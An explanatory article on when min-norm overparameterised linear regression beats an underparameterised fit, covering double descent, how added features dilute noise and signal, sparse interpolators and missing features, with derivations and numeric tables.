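# When an overparameterised linear regression beats an underparameterised one: feature count, noise and distribution shift

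## The two kinds of model and what it means to fit the data exactly

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. For example, it can estimate the price of a house by multiplying the house's floor area, age and distance from the nearest station each by a weight and adding the results. The inputs are the features, the price is the label, and fitting the model means choosing the weights using training samples, here houses with known prices. The standard textbook advice has long been to keep the number of weights well below the number of samples, because a model with too many weights starts to fit random variation in its training data. Large neural networks cast doubt on that advice, since many fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Linear regression with more weights than samples is the simplest setting where this happens, and its error has an exact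 formula.

### Features, weights and errors

Write n for the number of training samples and p for the number of features, which is also the number of fitted weights. The usual assumption is that every label obeys

y = x·w* + ε

where x is the list of features, w* is the vector of true weights, and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². That variance is the noise level. It covers whatever the features do not account for, such as a seller in a hurry or a typing mistake in the register. The squared length of w* is the signal strength S, and S/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. A useful benchmark is the zero predictor, which sets every weight to zero and so misses the whole of S.

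Training error is the average squared gap between predictions and labels on the n samples used for fitting. Test error is the expected squared gap on a new sample. Most exact results on test error come from one setting, in which the features are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) still treats this as the standard regression model. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, also assume that the modeller doesn't know in advance which features matter, and so picks a set of p features wide enough to include all the relevant ones. The other features in the set have true weights of zero.

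In this test bed, if the fitted weights are ŵ, the prediction misses a new label by x·(ŵ − w*) − ε. The noise on a new sample is independent of the fit, so the mean squared error is the sum of the two parts' mean squares. Because the features are independent with unit variance, the first part's mean square is the squared distance between ŵ and w*. Test error is therefore that squared distance plus σ². The squared distance is the model error, and it equals the test error on noise-free data. No choice of weights can remove the extra σ², so *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) follows a common convention and subtracts it. Other papers leave it in, so their formulas for test error are larger by σ².

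Both assumptions do real work. With independent unit-variance Gaussian features every direction in weight space is like every other, so the expected error depends on w* only through its length. It makes no difference whether one feature carries all the signal or a thousand features share it. The Gaussian shape itself is less important: Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that the same error formulas hold in the limit of large n and p for other independent unit-variance features, provided that their tails are not too heavy. (Unequal variances are a different matter and change several conclusions.)

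Under the second assumption, the added features carry no signal, so S stays the same as p grows. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) drop this assumption in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. They fit p features out of a larger pool and find that the omitted ones act exactly like additional label noise, making the effective noise level σ² plus the squared length of the omitted weights.

### Two ways to choose the weights

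The matrix X has n rows, each holding the feature vector of one training sample, and p columns, one for each feature. The vector y holds the labels. Ordinary least squares finds the weights w that minimise the squared length of Xw − y.

When p is below n, one weight vector fits the data best, ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the model is underparameterised, or small. When p is above n, infinitely many weight vectors give Xw = y exactly, and the model is overparameterised, or large. These terms depend on the number of samples, so a model with a thousand weights is small if it has ten thousand samples and large if it has a hundred.

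Least squares alone does not determine a large model's weights, so a further rule is needed. The common rule is to choose the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. This is the min-norm interpolator ("interpolating" means fitting every training label exactly), given by ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, a single sample with feature values 1 and 2 and label 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it exactly, including (1, 0), whose sum of squares is 1, and (0, 1/2), whose sum of squares is 1/4. The min-norm choice is (1/5, 2/5), whose sum of squares is 1/5.

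The rule would be an arbitrary convention if ordinary training did not lead to the same place. Gradient descent, the workhorse of machine learning, begins with some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. For least squares each step is

w ← w + t·Xᵀ(y − Xw)

with t the step size. Whatever the residual y − Xw happens to be, the added term is a combination of the rows of X, that is, of the training samples' own feature vectors. If the weights start at zero, they remain such a combination for ever. Hastie and colleagues show in a few lines that this settles the outcome. With a small enough step size the process converges to a least-squares solution, and only one least-squares solution is a combination of the training feature vectors. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all of them, and by Pythagoras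 adding a perpendicular piece can only make the weight vector longer. So the one that gradient descent reaches is also the shortest.

In Zhao's example, every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from zero, the weights move along the line (c, 2c) and stop where c + 4c = 1, which gives (1/5, 2/5). The result depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), the same procedure ends at (2.2, −0.6). These weights also fit the sample exactly, but their sum of squares is 5.2 because the steps never change the perpendicular part.

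Ridge regression gives a third way to reach the same weights. It adds a penalty on the squared weights to the least-squares objective, and its solution approaches the min-norm interpolator as the penalty strength goes to zero. Many papers therefore call the interpolator "ridgeless" regression.

### What an exact fit means

An ordinary small regression generally does not fit its data exactly. It has n equations to satisfy, one for each sample, but only p weights, where p is less than n. Noise in the labels makes the equations inconsistent, so least squares returns the weights with the smallest total squared error.

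Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, derive how large the miss is. Least squares replaces the label vector with its projection onto the p-dimensional space that the columns of X span. The noise-free part of the labels, Xw*, lies in that space already, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The noise has a component along p directions inside the space, which ends up in the fit, and a component along the n − p directions outside it, which remains as the residual. Each direction carries variance σ² on average. Dividing by n gives the expected training error of a small model:

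σ²(1 − p/n)

With 100 samples and σ² = 1, the expected training error is 0.9 for a model with 10 features, 0.5 with 50 and 0.01 with 99. The true weights have an expected training error of 1. The error falls as features are added because the model fits more of the noise, so a lower training error doesn't mean a better model.

The expression reaches zero at p = n, the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough weights to match every label. Below the threshold, the model fits the data exactly only if σ² is zero and no relevant feature is missing. (If a relevant feature is missing, its contribution acts as noise, and the formula applies with the larger effective noise level.) In that case the true weights w* satisfy all n equations and least squares has a unique solution, so the small model recovers w*. Its model error is then zero, and no larger model can beat it as long as the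 test task has the same true weights. Extra features can help only if there is noise, a missing feature, or a difference between training and test.

An exact fit by a large model means much less. Take Zhao's single sample and suppose that the true weights are (1, 0), with no noise. The min-norm interpolator has weights (1/5, 2/5). It fits the label exactly, but its squared distance from the true weights is 0.8, compared with a signal strength of 1, because it has moved much of the weight to the second feature, which has no effect on the label. A second sample with features 3 and 1 and label 3 would leave (1, 0) as the only solution. In general, n samples determine the weights along n directions of a p-dimensional space and give no information about the others. The fraction of directions left undetermined, r = 1 − n/p, is the unfitted share. With 400 features and 100 samples, it is 0.75.

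Muthukumar and colleagues point out that once features outnumber samples, every solution that minimises the training error also fits the noise in the labels. The true weights are not among these solutions, because they do not match the noisy labels.

Training error therefore cannot rank large models, because it is zero for all of them. The classical measure of a model's complexity, its degrees of freedom, fails in the same way, since Patil and colleagues note that it equals p for a small model and exactly n for every interpolator, however smooth. Even new labels at the training inputs would not separate the interpolators, which differ only in their predictions at new inputs. If the prices of the training houses were measured again, each interpolator would have an average squared error of 2σ², half from the old noise in its predictions and half from the new noise in the labels.

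### Two kinds of shift

So far, the training and test samples have come from the same source, but in practice they often do not. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways they can differ.

Under model shift, the relation between features and label changes. If someone fits a model to house prices before a new railway line opens and uses it afterwards, the houses are the same, but distance to the station has a different weight. In the linear setting, model shift is a change in w*. The task divergence δ² is the squared distance between the two true weight vectors, and S always refers to the task on which the model is tested. The literature on data streams, to which IEEE's *Concept drift* is a guide, uses the term "concept drift" for model shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive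 into Deep Learning, uses "concept shift" when the definition of the label itself changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the label does not. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) gives the example of hospitals that treat demographically different patients but apply the same diagnostic criteria. A small model that has recovered w* exactly remains correct under any covariate shift, but under model shift its weights are wrong. If the fit is imperfect, an error in a weight adds more to the test error when its feature varies more at test time, so test error on noise-free data no longer equals the squared distance between the fitted weights and w*.

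### Double descent

When the number of samples is fixed and features are added one at a time, the test error often falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error falls while the new features add useful information. It rises as the number of weights grows and the model fits more of the noise, and it peaks at the interpolation threshold, where only one weight vector matches all the labels and a slight change in the noise changes it greatly. Beyond the threshold the training error stays at zero, but the test error falls because many weight vectors now fit the data exactly and the min-norm rule picks one with small weights. The second descent may not end lower than the first. In the test bed, there is no first descent when a small model already contains every relevant feature. Each further feature only makes the fit more sensitive to noise, so the error rises from there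 to the peak.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, gave the curve its name and found it in random-feature models, two-layer neural networks and random forests. Trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, their random-feature model performed worst with 10,000 features, where it had no predictive ability. With more features, it beat the best of the small models. They suggested that earlier researchers may have missed the pattern because classical statistics works with small, fixed sets of features and because regularisation flattens the peak.

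The pattern was about thirty years old. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) list the precedents in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. Vallet and co-workers saw the peak in 1989 in experiments with min-norm regression on artificial data, Opper and co-workers proved a first theoretical result in 1990, and Duin published curves on real data in 2000 that look much like the modern ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also dates the phenomenon at least to Opper's work of 1989. Vallet's group varied the number of samples, n, and kept the number of features, p, fixed. The peak appears whichever of the two is varied, because it depends on their ratio, so more training data can make a large model worse if it brings n up towards p.

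The evidence suggests that the second descent happens because the weight vector gets shorter as features are added. In one demonstration, Belkin and colleagues fitted curves through ten points. With 40 random features, the norm of the weights, rescaled for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother. Hastie and colleagues explain the shrinkage by noting that the labels to match are the same, but with more columns in X the interpolator can spread the fit over more weights and make each one smaller. This applies to the useful signal in the labels as well as the noise.

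## How a large model dilutes noise and signal

In the Gaussian test bed, when the training and test tasks have the same true weights, the expected model error has an exact formula on each side of the interpolation threshold. For a small model it is

pσ²/(n − p − 1), for p ≤ n − 2

and for a large model fitted by the min-norm rule it is

(1 − n/p)S + nσ²/(p − n − 1), for p ≥ n + 2

Breiman and Freedman derived the small-model formula in 1983, and Belkin and colleagues added the large-model one in their paper on weak features. Both formulas average over the random features and the random noise in the training set. The small model's error comes from noise alone and rises with every added feature. Adding features to the large model reduces the noise term but increases a second term, which grows towards S.

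### The small model

Putting y = Xw* + ε into the least-squares formula gives

ŵ = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

When a small model contains all the relevant features, its estimated weights equal the true weights plus an error due only to noise. The formula therefore does not include S, and the model recovers strong and weak signals equally well.

The model error is the squared length of the noise part. Averaged over the noise, it equals σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry corresponds to one feature and equals 1/‖r‖², where r is the part of that feature's column in X that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. If a feature nearly duplicates a combination of the others, r is short and the feature's weight is very uncertain.

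With Gaussian features the remainder is easy to describe. The column has n independent standard normal entries, and removing p − 1 directions leaves n − p + 1 independent standard normal coordinates. The sum of their squares follows the chi-squared distribution with k = n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of one over such a variable is 1/(k − 2). So each diagonal entry averages 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up p of them and multiplying by σ² gives the formula. Statisticians call the distribution of XᵀX a Wishart distribution, and in their terms the calculation is the mean of the inverse Wishart:

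E[(XᵀX)⁻¹] = I/(n − p − 1)

where I is the identity matrix. With 50 samples and 10 features, each fitted weight has a variance of σ²/39, and the ten together give a model error of 0.26σ².

### How much of the signal a large model keeps

The same substitution in the min-norm formula gives

ŵ = Πw* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where Π = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

Here ŵ no longer contains all of w*, because the matrix Π projects w* onto the subspace spanned by the n training feature vectors and removes the part perpendicular to it. The noise part of ŵ lies inside that subspace, so it is perpendicular to the removed part of w*. By Pythagoras their squared lengths add, so the model error is the sum of a signal term and a noise term.

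The signal term depends on how much of w* the projection Π keeps. With three features and two samples, Π projects w* onto a randomly tilted plane in three-dimensional space, and Πw* keeps two thirds of the squared length of w* on average. In general, if Π is applied to unit vectors along p perpendicular axes, the squared lengths of the projections always add up to n, the dimension of the subspace. Gaussian features are distributed the same way in every direction, so each unit vector keeps n/p of its squared length on average, and so does w*. The fit therefore keeps nS/p of the squared signal on average and loses (1 − n/p)S, which is the unfitted share r times S.

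The loss has two parts, which Muthukumar and colleagues call bleeding and contamination. Suppose that n = 50, p = 100 and a single feature carries the whole signal with a true weight of 1. The fitted weight on that feature averages 0.5, and this shortfall adds about 0.25 to the model error. The fit spreads the rest of the signal over the other 99 features, which do not affect the labels, and the squares of their weights add up to about another 0.25. The total is 0.5, which matches the formula.

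Multiplying all the weights by p/n would correct the average shortfall, but it would also multiply the spurious weights, and no rescaling can recover the signal in the unseen directions. On noise-free data, multiplying by p/n would raise the model error from (1 − n/p)S to (p/n − 1)S, or from 0.9S to 9S when p = 500.

Muthukumar and colleagues also give a version of the argument without random matrices. The features are 500 waves of different frequencies, sampled at 50 evenly spaced points. At those points, each wave has the same values as nine others, so the waves form groups of ten. If the true function is one wave with coefficient 1, the min-norm rule gives all ten waves in its group a coefficient of 0.1, since an even split has the smallest sum of squares. Their sum matches the true function at the sample points but not between those points. The squared error is 0.9² for the true wave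 plus nine times 0.1² for the others, which is 0.90, or 1 − 50/500.

### Why extra features make noise less harmful

When a model is fitted to one training sample whose label is pure noise, ε, the min-norm weights are εx/‖x‖², where x is the sample's feature vector. Their squared length is ε²/‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about p, the model error is about σ²/p, or exactly σ²/(p − 2) on average. On the training sample, the p small contributions to the prediction all have the same sign and add up to ε. On a new sample, their signs are random, so they mostly cancel. With 1,000 features, the fitted noise adds an error of about 0.03σ to a typical new prediction.

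With n samples, the model must fit n such labels at once, and fitting the noise in one must not change its predictions for the others. Weights that change only one prediction have to use the part of that sample's feature vector that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 vectors. This part has p − n + 1 independent standard normal coordinates, so one over its squared length averages 1/(p − n − 1). Each of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is one over such a squared length. The noise term is σ² times the sum of these entries, so it averages nσ²/(p − n − 1), which is the small-model formula with n and p exchanged. Each added feature lengthens the perpendicular parts, so smaller weights can fit the noise.

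For large n and p the "− 1" hardly matters, and the large model's error becomes a function of the unfitted share alone:

rS + σ²(1 − r)/r

Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, call this limit, together with its small-model counterpart, the canonical double descent curve. Their version includes the unavoidable σ² on new labels. They use the curve as a baseline for measuring the effect of correlated features, which can change its height and move its peak.

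### Why the error peaks near p = n

On both sides of the threshold, the noise term depends on the mean of 1/X, where X is a chi-squared variable with |n − p| + 1 degrees of freedom. With one or two degrees of freedom, X is close to zero often enough to make that mean infinite. The expected model error is therefore infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1 if there is any noise. Any single training set still gives a finite error, but a few give errors so large that the average diverges. Away from the threshold such sets are rare, and Belkin and colleagues prove that for large n and p the error on one training set is close to its expected value with high probability.

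The singular values of X explain the unlucky cases. They measure how strongly the predictions on the training data respond to a change in the weights along different directions. Fitting noise along a direction with singular value s takes a weight change proportional to 1/s. Muthukumar and colleagues use a standard result that, for Gaussian features and p above n, the singular values lie roughly between √p − √n and √p + √n. With n = 50 and p = 60, the range is 0.7 to 14.8, so fitting noise in the weakest direction takes weights about twenty times as large as fitting the same noise in the strongest. With p = 5,000, the range is 64 to 78, so fitting the same noise takes only small weights in any direction.

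The signal term does not contribute to the peak, because it is zero at p = n and rises smoothly from there. Without noise, the error would therefore climb steadily towards S as features were added beyond n, with no second descent.

### The formulas in numbers

The table gives the expected model error for 50 samples, a signal strength of 1 and two noise levels. The zero predictor's error is 1 throughout.

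| p | Model | Signal term | Noise term, σ² = 0.25 | Model error, σ² = 0.25 | Noise term, σ² = 4 | Model error, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | small | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 40 | small | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 60 | large | 0.167 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 100 | large | 0.500 | 0.255 | 0.755 | 4.08 | 4.58 |
| 500 | large | 0.900 | 0.028 | 0.928 | 0.445 | 1.35 |
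| 5,000 | large | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.040 | 1.03 |

At the low noise level the large model's error falls and then rises again. Between 60 and 100 features the drop in the noise term outweighs the growing loss of signal, and after that there is little noise left to remove. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero puts the bottom at

p = (n + 1)/(1 − √(σ²/S))

which is 102 features here, with an error of 0.755. This minimum exists only if S exceeds σ². At the high noise level the error keeps falling as features are added, but it never goes below 1. Hastie and colleagues found the same two patterns in the limit of large n and p, with the change at a signal-to-noise ratio of one.

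Adding features to a large model can therefore greatly reduce its error without making it a good model. At σ² = 4, going from 60 to 5,000 features reduces the error from 22.4 to 1.03, which is still slightly worse than always predicting zero.

### The least that any interpolator can pay

The min-norm rule is only one way of choosing among the exact fits, so one might hope for another that handles noise better. Muthukumar and colleagues show in a few lines that none exists. Any interpolator satisfies Xŵ = y, and y = Xw* + ε, so

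X(ŵ − w*) = ε

The error vector ŵ − w* is thus an exact fit to the noise. The minimum-norm exact fit is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, so for every training set, the model error of every interpolator is at least εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, give the expected value of this lower bound as nσ²/(p − n − 1), and show that for Gaussian features it is the same whatever their variances and correlations.

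This equals the noise term of the min-norm interpolator. In the test bed, the min-norm rule therefore fits noise as well as possible, and its error exceeds the floor only because it loses signal. An ideal interpolator would add the minimum-norm fit of the noise to w*, but building it requires knowing w*.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that with high probability the floor is at least of order σ²n/p. It shrinks towards zero, making the noise harmless, only if the number of features grows faster than the number of samples. With twice as many features as samples, it stays of order σ² however large the data set. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. When only a few features matter, the lasso's error can go to zero even with p in fixed proportion to n, because the lasso doesn't have to fit the labels exactly.

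### Sparse interpolators keep the signal and spread noise badly

If only a few features carry signal, preferring weight vectors with few non-zero entries is the obvious way to lose less of it. The ℓ1 interpolator, also known as basis pursuit, picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In Zhao's single-sample example, the min-norm weights (1/5, 2/5) have an absolute sum of 0.6, while (0, 1/2) has 0.5, so the ℓ1 interpolator puts all the weight on the second feature. In general it uses at most n features, however many are available.

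For a sparse signal without noise this works very well, and the ℓ1 interpolator recovers the true weights exactly where the min-norm interpolator loses most of them. The same frugality is a handicap with noise, as Muthukumar and colleagues show with a counting argument. Suppose that the rule fits the noise using n of the p columns of X. Even for the best choice of n columns, the largest squared singular value is only of order n·ln(p/n). The noise vector has a squared length of about nσ², so the weights that fit it must have a squared length of at least order

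σ²/ln(p/n)

The min-norm interpolator uses all p columns of the feature matrix. When p is much larger than n, the matrix's squared singular values are about p, which gives a noise term of σ²n/p. Doubling the number of features therefore halves the noise term, whereas halving it for the ℓ1 interpolator requires squaring p/n.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that this rate is exact. For Gaussian features and a sufficiently sparse signal, the model error of the ℓ1 interpolator is σ²/ln(p/n) plus smaller terms, as long as p is well above n but not exponentially large. The error goes to zero when p grows as a power of n greater than one, which disproved an earlier conjecture, but only very slowly.

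One of their simulations has 400 samples, 20,000 features and a single relevant feature with weight 1. The formulas give a noise term of 0.26σ² for the ℓ1 interpolator and 0.02σ² for the min-norm one, so the ℓ1 interpolator is about twelve times as sensitive to noise. But the min-norm interpolator loses 98 per cent of the squared signal, so its error is close to 1 even when the labels are nearly clean. By these formulas, the ℓ1 interpolator has the lower error until σ² passes about 4.2 times the signal strength. Muthukumar and colleagues also found that sparse methods did far better than the min-norm interpolator with 5,000 samples and 500 relevant features.

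The ℓ1 results are also more fragile. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) replaces the Gaussian features with features that take only two values, plus or minus a fixed size. With a suitable noise distribution, the ℓ1 interpolator's error then grows at least in proportion to σ²·ln n, with a probability that does not vanish. Wang and colleagues had also simulated two-valued features and found an error close to the Gaussian rate. The findings are compatible because the negative result concerns a specially constructed case, but that result rules out a general guarantee for well-behaved features. Adding features also may not reduce the error steadily. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) cites work by Ju and colleagues in which the ℓ1 interpolator has a double descent curve shaped differently from the min-norm one.

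Muthukumar and colleagues combine the two rules in a hybrid interpolator. It first estimates the sparse signal with a method such as the lasso, which leaves the noise unfitted, and then adds the min-norm fit to whatever remains of the labels. If k features are relevant, its model error is of order

σ²·k·ln(p/k)/n + σ²n/p

The k·ln(p/k)/n term is the error from having to find the relevant features, which no method can avoid, and the n/p term is the lower limit on error for interpolators. No interpolator can improve on the sum of the two by more than a constant factor across all sparse problems. The hybrid helps only if the signal is sparse, and someone who knows it is sparse could instead stop after the lasso step and leave the noise unfitted.

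### The price: a drift towards the zero predictor

Without sparsity or some other structure, the loss of signal cannot be avoided. As p grows with n fixed, the share n/p that the projection keeps and the noise term both go to zero, and the large model's error approaches S. Hastie and colleagues prove this for the min-norm interpolator in the limit of large n and p. Muthukumar and colleagues saw it in simulations with 5,000 samples.

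Whether the error approaches S from above or below depends on the noise. The large model beats the zero predictor only if the signal it keeps, nS/p, exceeds the noise it takes in, nσ²/(p − n − 1). That requires

S/σ² > p/(p − n − 1)

With 50 samples, a model with 60 features beats the zero predictor only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 6.7. The threshold falls to 2.04 with 100 features and 1.01 with 5,000. A very large model beats the zero predictor at almost any ratio above one, but the margin shrinks like n(S − σ²)/p.

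More data helps only in proportion. Keeping half of the squared signal takes half as many samples as there are features, whether p is 100 or 100,000. (Features with unequal variances can escape this rule if the signal lies in the few strong ones.)

In the last row of the table, at σ² = 0.25, the model with 5,000 features still fits all 50 training labels, but its predictions on new samples are close to zero. Their root-mean-square size is 0.11, compared with 1.12 for the labels.

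## Which model wins when nothing shifts

When the training and test data come from the same source, with the same true weights, the small model's error comes only from noise. The large model's error combines noise with lost signal in proportions that depend on its size, so a fair comparison is between a given small model and a large model of the best size. Which one wins depends heavily on whether the small model contains every relevant feature.

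### When the small model has every relevant feature

Recall that for S above σ² the large model's error is lowest at

p = (n + 1)/(1 − σ/√S)

At this size p − n − 1 equals p·σ/√S, so the noise term nσ²/(p − n − 1) simplifies to nσ√S/p. Adding the signal term and substituting for p gives the lowest expected error that a min-norm interpolator can reach in the Gaussian test bed:

S·[1 − (1 − σ/√S)²·n/(n + 1)]

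When S exceeds σ², the overparameterised model's lowest error is close to 2σ√S − σ², unless n is very small. When S is at most σ², the error keeps falling towards S as the model grows but never reaches it, so no finite size is best.

The comparison with the small model is easiest after adding σ² to both errors, which turns them into test errors on noisy labels. For large n the small model's test error is σ²/(1 − p/n). The best large model's is 2σ√S if S exceeds σ², and S + σ² otherwise. Write SNR for S/σ² and p for the small model's feature count. Setting the two test errors equal shows that the large model wins when

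p/n > 1 − 1/(2√SNR), if SNR is above 1

p/n > SNR/(1 + SNR), if SNR is 1 or less

The two expressions agree at SNR = 1, where both equal one half. The table works out the rule for several signal-to-noise ratios.

| SNR | Best large size, as a multiple of n | Its model error, as a share of S | Large model wins if the small model's p/n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | infinite | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.50 |
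| 2 | 3.4 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

When noise is at least as strong as signal, as in the first two rows, a large model has the lower error only where both models are worse than predicting zero every time. Hastie and colleagues show that SNR/(1 + SNR) is also the value of p/n at which a small model stops beating this zero predictor. Where the large model wins, its error is still slightly higher than the zero predictor's.

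With 50 samples, S = 1 and σ = 0.3, the SNR is about 11, and the rule puts the switch at p/n = 0.85, or 42.5 features. The exact formulas for 50 samples put it between 41 and 42. A small model with 40 features has an expected error of 0.40, which clearly beats the best large model, with 73 features and an error of 0.52 (0.51 by the large-n approximation). A small model with 45 features has an error of 1.01, which is worse than the zero predictor's, because it has only five more samples than features to average out the noise.

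Size matters for the large model too. A small model with 43 features has an error of 0.645, and only large models with between 61 and 118 features do better. Below that range the large model is too close to its own peak, and above it the model loses too much signal. The optimum is also lopsided. With 60 features, 13 below the best size, the error is 0.67, while with 100 features, 27 above it, the error is only 0.59. Someone unsure of the best size should therefore choose too many features rather than too few. (A tuned ridge penalty, which a later section takes up, does better than the min-norm rule at every size, so "best" here means best among min-norm interpolators.)

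More noise favours the large model. With 40 features and 50 samples, the small model has the lower error until σ reaches about 0.37. At σ = 0.5, its error is 1.11, against 0.75 for the best large model. Noise increases both models' errors, but the small model's error grows faster because the large model can add features to dilute the noise. At σ = 1, however, the large model no longer beats the zero predictor.

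*Generalization Performance of Transfer Learning* (Ju, Lin and colleagues, 2023) concludes that heavy noise is what makes a large model better than a small one. The paper fitted weights on one task and reused them on another with the same true weights on the shared features. When the first task's noise had a standard deviation of 3, the error fell throughout the overparameterised range and could drop below its values for small models. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it mostly rose. That agrees with the formulas, but even under heavy noise the error at very large feature counts is unimpressive. As the first task's feature count grows, the paper's upper bound on the error in the reused weights tends to the squared length of the true shared weights, which is the error of setting all those weights to zero.

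The rule also implies that a large model loses its advantage once there is enough data. Suppose a problem has 100 relevant features and the modeller knows which they are. The large model has lower error only until the sample size passes about 111 if the SNR is 25, or about 133 if the SNR is 4. With more data than that, ordinary least squares on the 100 features is better, and its error keeps falling towards zero.

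Hastie and colleagues describe the small model's advantage in another way. When every model on the curve contains the whole signal, the curve is lowest at p/n = 0, where the model has only a few features and n is so much larger that the noise averages out. A large model can win only if the relevant features are numerous or the modeller cannot tell which they are.

### When relevant features are missing

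If there are more relevant features than samples, no small model can contain them all. Let M be the squared length of the true weights on the omitted features, so that the included features carry a signal of S − M. The model error now counts the omitted weights too, since leaving a feature out amounts to setting its weight to zero. Belkin and colleagues derive the exact expected error for each kind of model. After subtracting σ² from their formulas, the small model's error is

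M + (M + σ²)·p/(n − p − 1)

and the large model's is

M + (1 − n/p)(S − M) + (M + σ²)·n/(p − n − 1)

The missing signal M appears in the first term as signal the model cannot predict, and in the noise term as the extra label noise described earlier. Because the features are independent, the omitted ones add a random amount to each label that is unrelated to the included ones, so it affects the fit in the same way as ordinary noise. Ju and colleagues also treat missing features as noise in their transfer problem.

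Hastie and colleagues prove the matching result for non-Gaussian features in the limit of large n and p. The result depends on the omitted features only through their total signal, so there can be infinitely many of them. Hastie and colleagues also treat correlated Gaussian features, where the included features can predict part of the omitted signal and only the rest acts as noise.

The consequences are clearest without label noise. Suppose the signal, with S = 1, is spread evenly over 500 features, there are 50 samples, and the modeller picks features at random. The zero predictor's error is 1.

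| Features used | Signal in omitted features | Included signal lost in the fit | Error from fitting the omitted signal as noise | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.94 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0 | 4.09 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.72 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

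The labels here have no noise, yet the error peaks at the interpolation threshold. Ten features hold 2 per cent of the signal. The other 98 per cent acts as noise in the labels, and estimating the ten weights from those labels adds 0.25 to the error, far more than the 0.02 that the features can remove. A model needs at least 276 features to beat predicting zero, and the error is lowest with all 500.

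With 50 samples for 500 features, even the best fit loses nine tenths of the signal, so the extra features win here only because the alternatives are poor.

The same formula shows how much signal a small model needs. Its error is below S only if

S − M > (S + σ²)·p/(n − 1)

The left side is the signal that the chosen features carry, and S + σ² is the variance of the labels. So a model with p features beats the zero predictor only if those features account for more than p/(n − 1) of that variance. With 50 samples, ten features must account for more than 20 per cent of it. If the model includes all the relevant features, the condition reduces to the low-SNR rule of the previous table, apart from the difference between n and n − 1.

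Random choice cannot meet this standard when features are plentiful. If D features share the signal and the modeller picks p of them at random, the chosen ones carry p/D of it on average. When D is n − 1 or more, that is too little at every p, whatever the noise level. Belkin and colleagues accordingly find that the error rises from p = 0 all the way to the threshold, then falls until the model uses all D features. The full model beats the zero predictor, and so every small model, if

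S/σ² > D/(D − n − 1)

The paper plots a case with D = 100, n = 40, S = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Its formula gives a model error of 1.68 with 20 random features and 0.63 with all 100. The SNR is 25, well above the required 1.7.

These figures are averages over the random choice of features, and the spread around them depends on how the signal is distributed. If 500 features share the signal evenly, every set of ten gives the same expected error of 1.23. If one feature carries the whole signal, a random set of ten misses it 98 times in 100 and has an error of 1.26. The other two times, the set includes that feature and, without noise, the model recovers the signal exactly. The average is again 1.23, although almost no model has that error. Belkin and colleagues bound the spread in terms of the largest true weight, and the bound is tight only when the signal is spread over many weak features.

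The conclusion does not depend on Gaussian features. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) extends another of Belkin and colleagues' models to noisy data. The features are waves of D different frequencies, the true weights are random with a total signal of 1, and both the samples and the features in the model are random subsets. Xu and colleagues conclude that large models tend to win when noise is low and that small ones may win when it is high. Their formulas show more precisely that if σ² is below 1, the best large model uses all D waves and has an error of 1 − (1 − σ²)·n/D, which is lower than any small model's. If σ² is 1 or more, the best small model has no features and always predicts zero.

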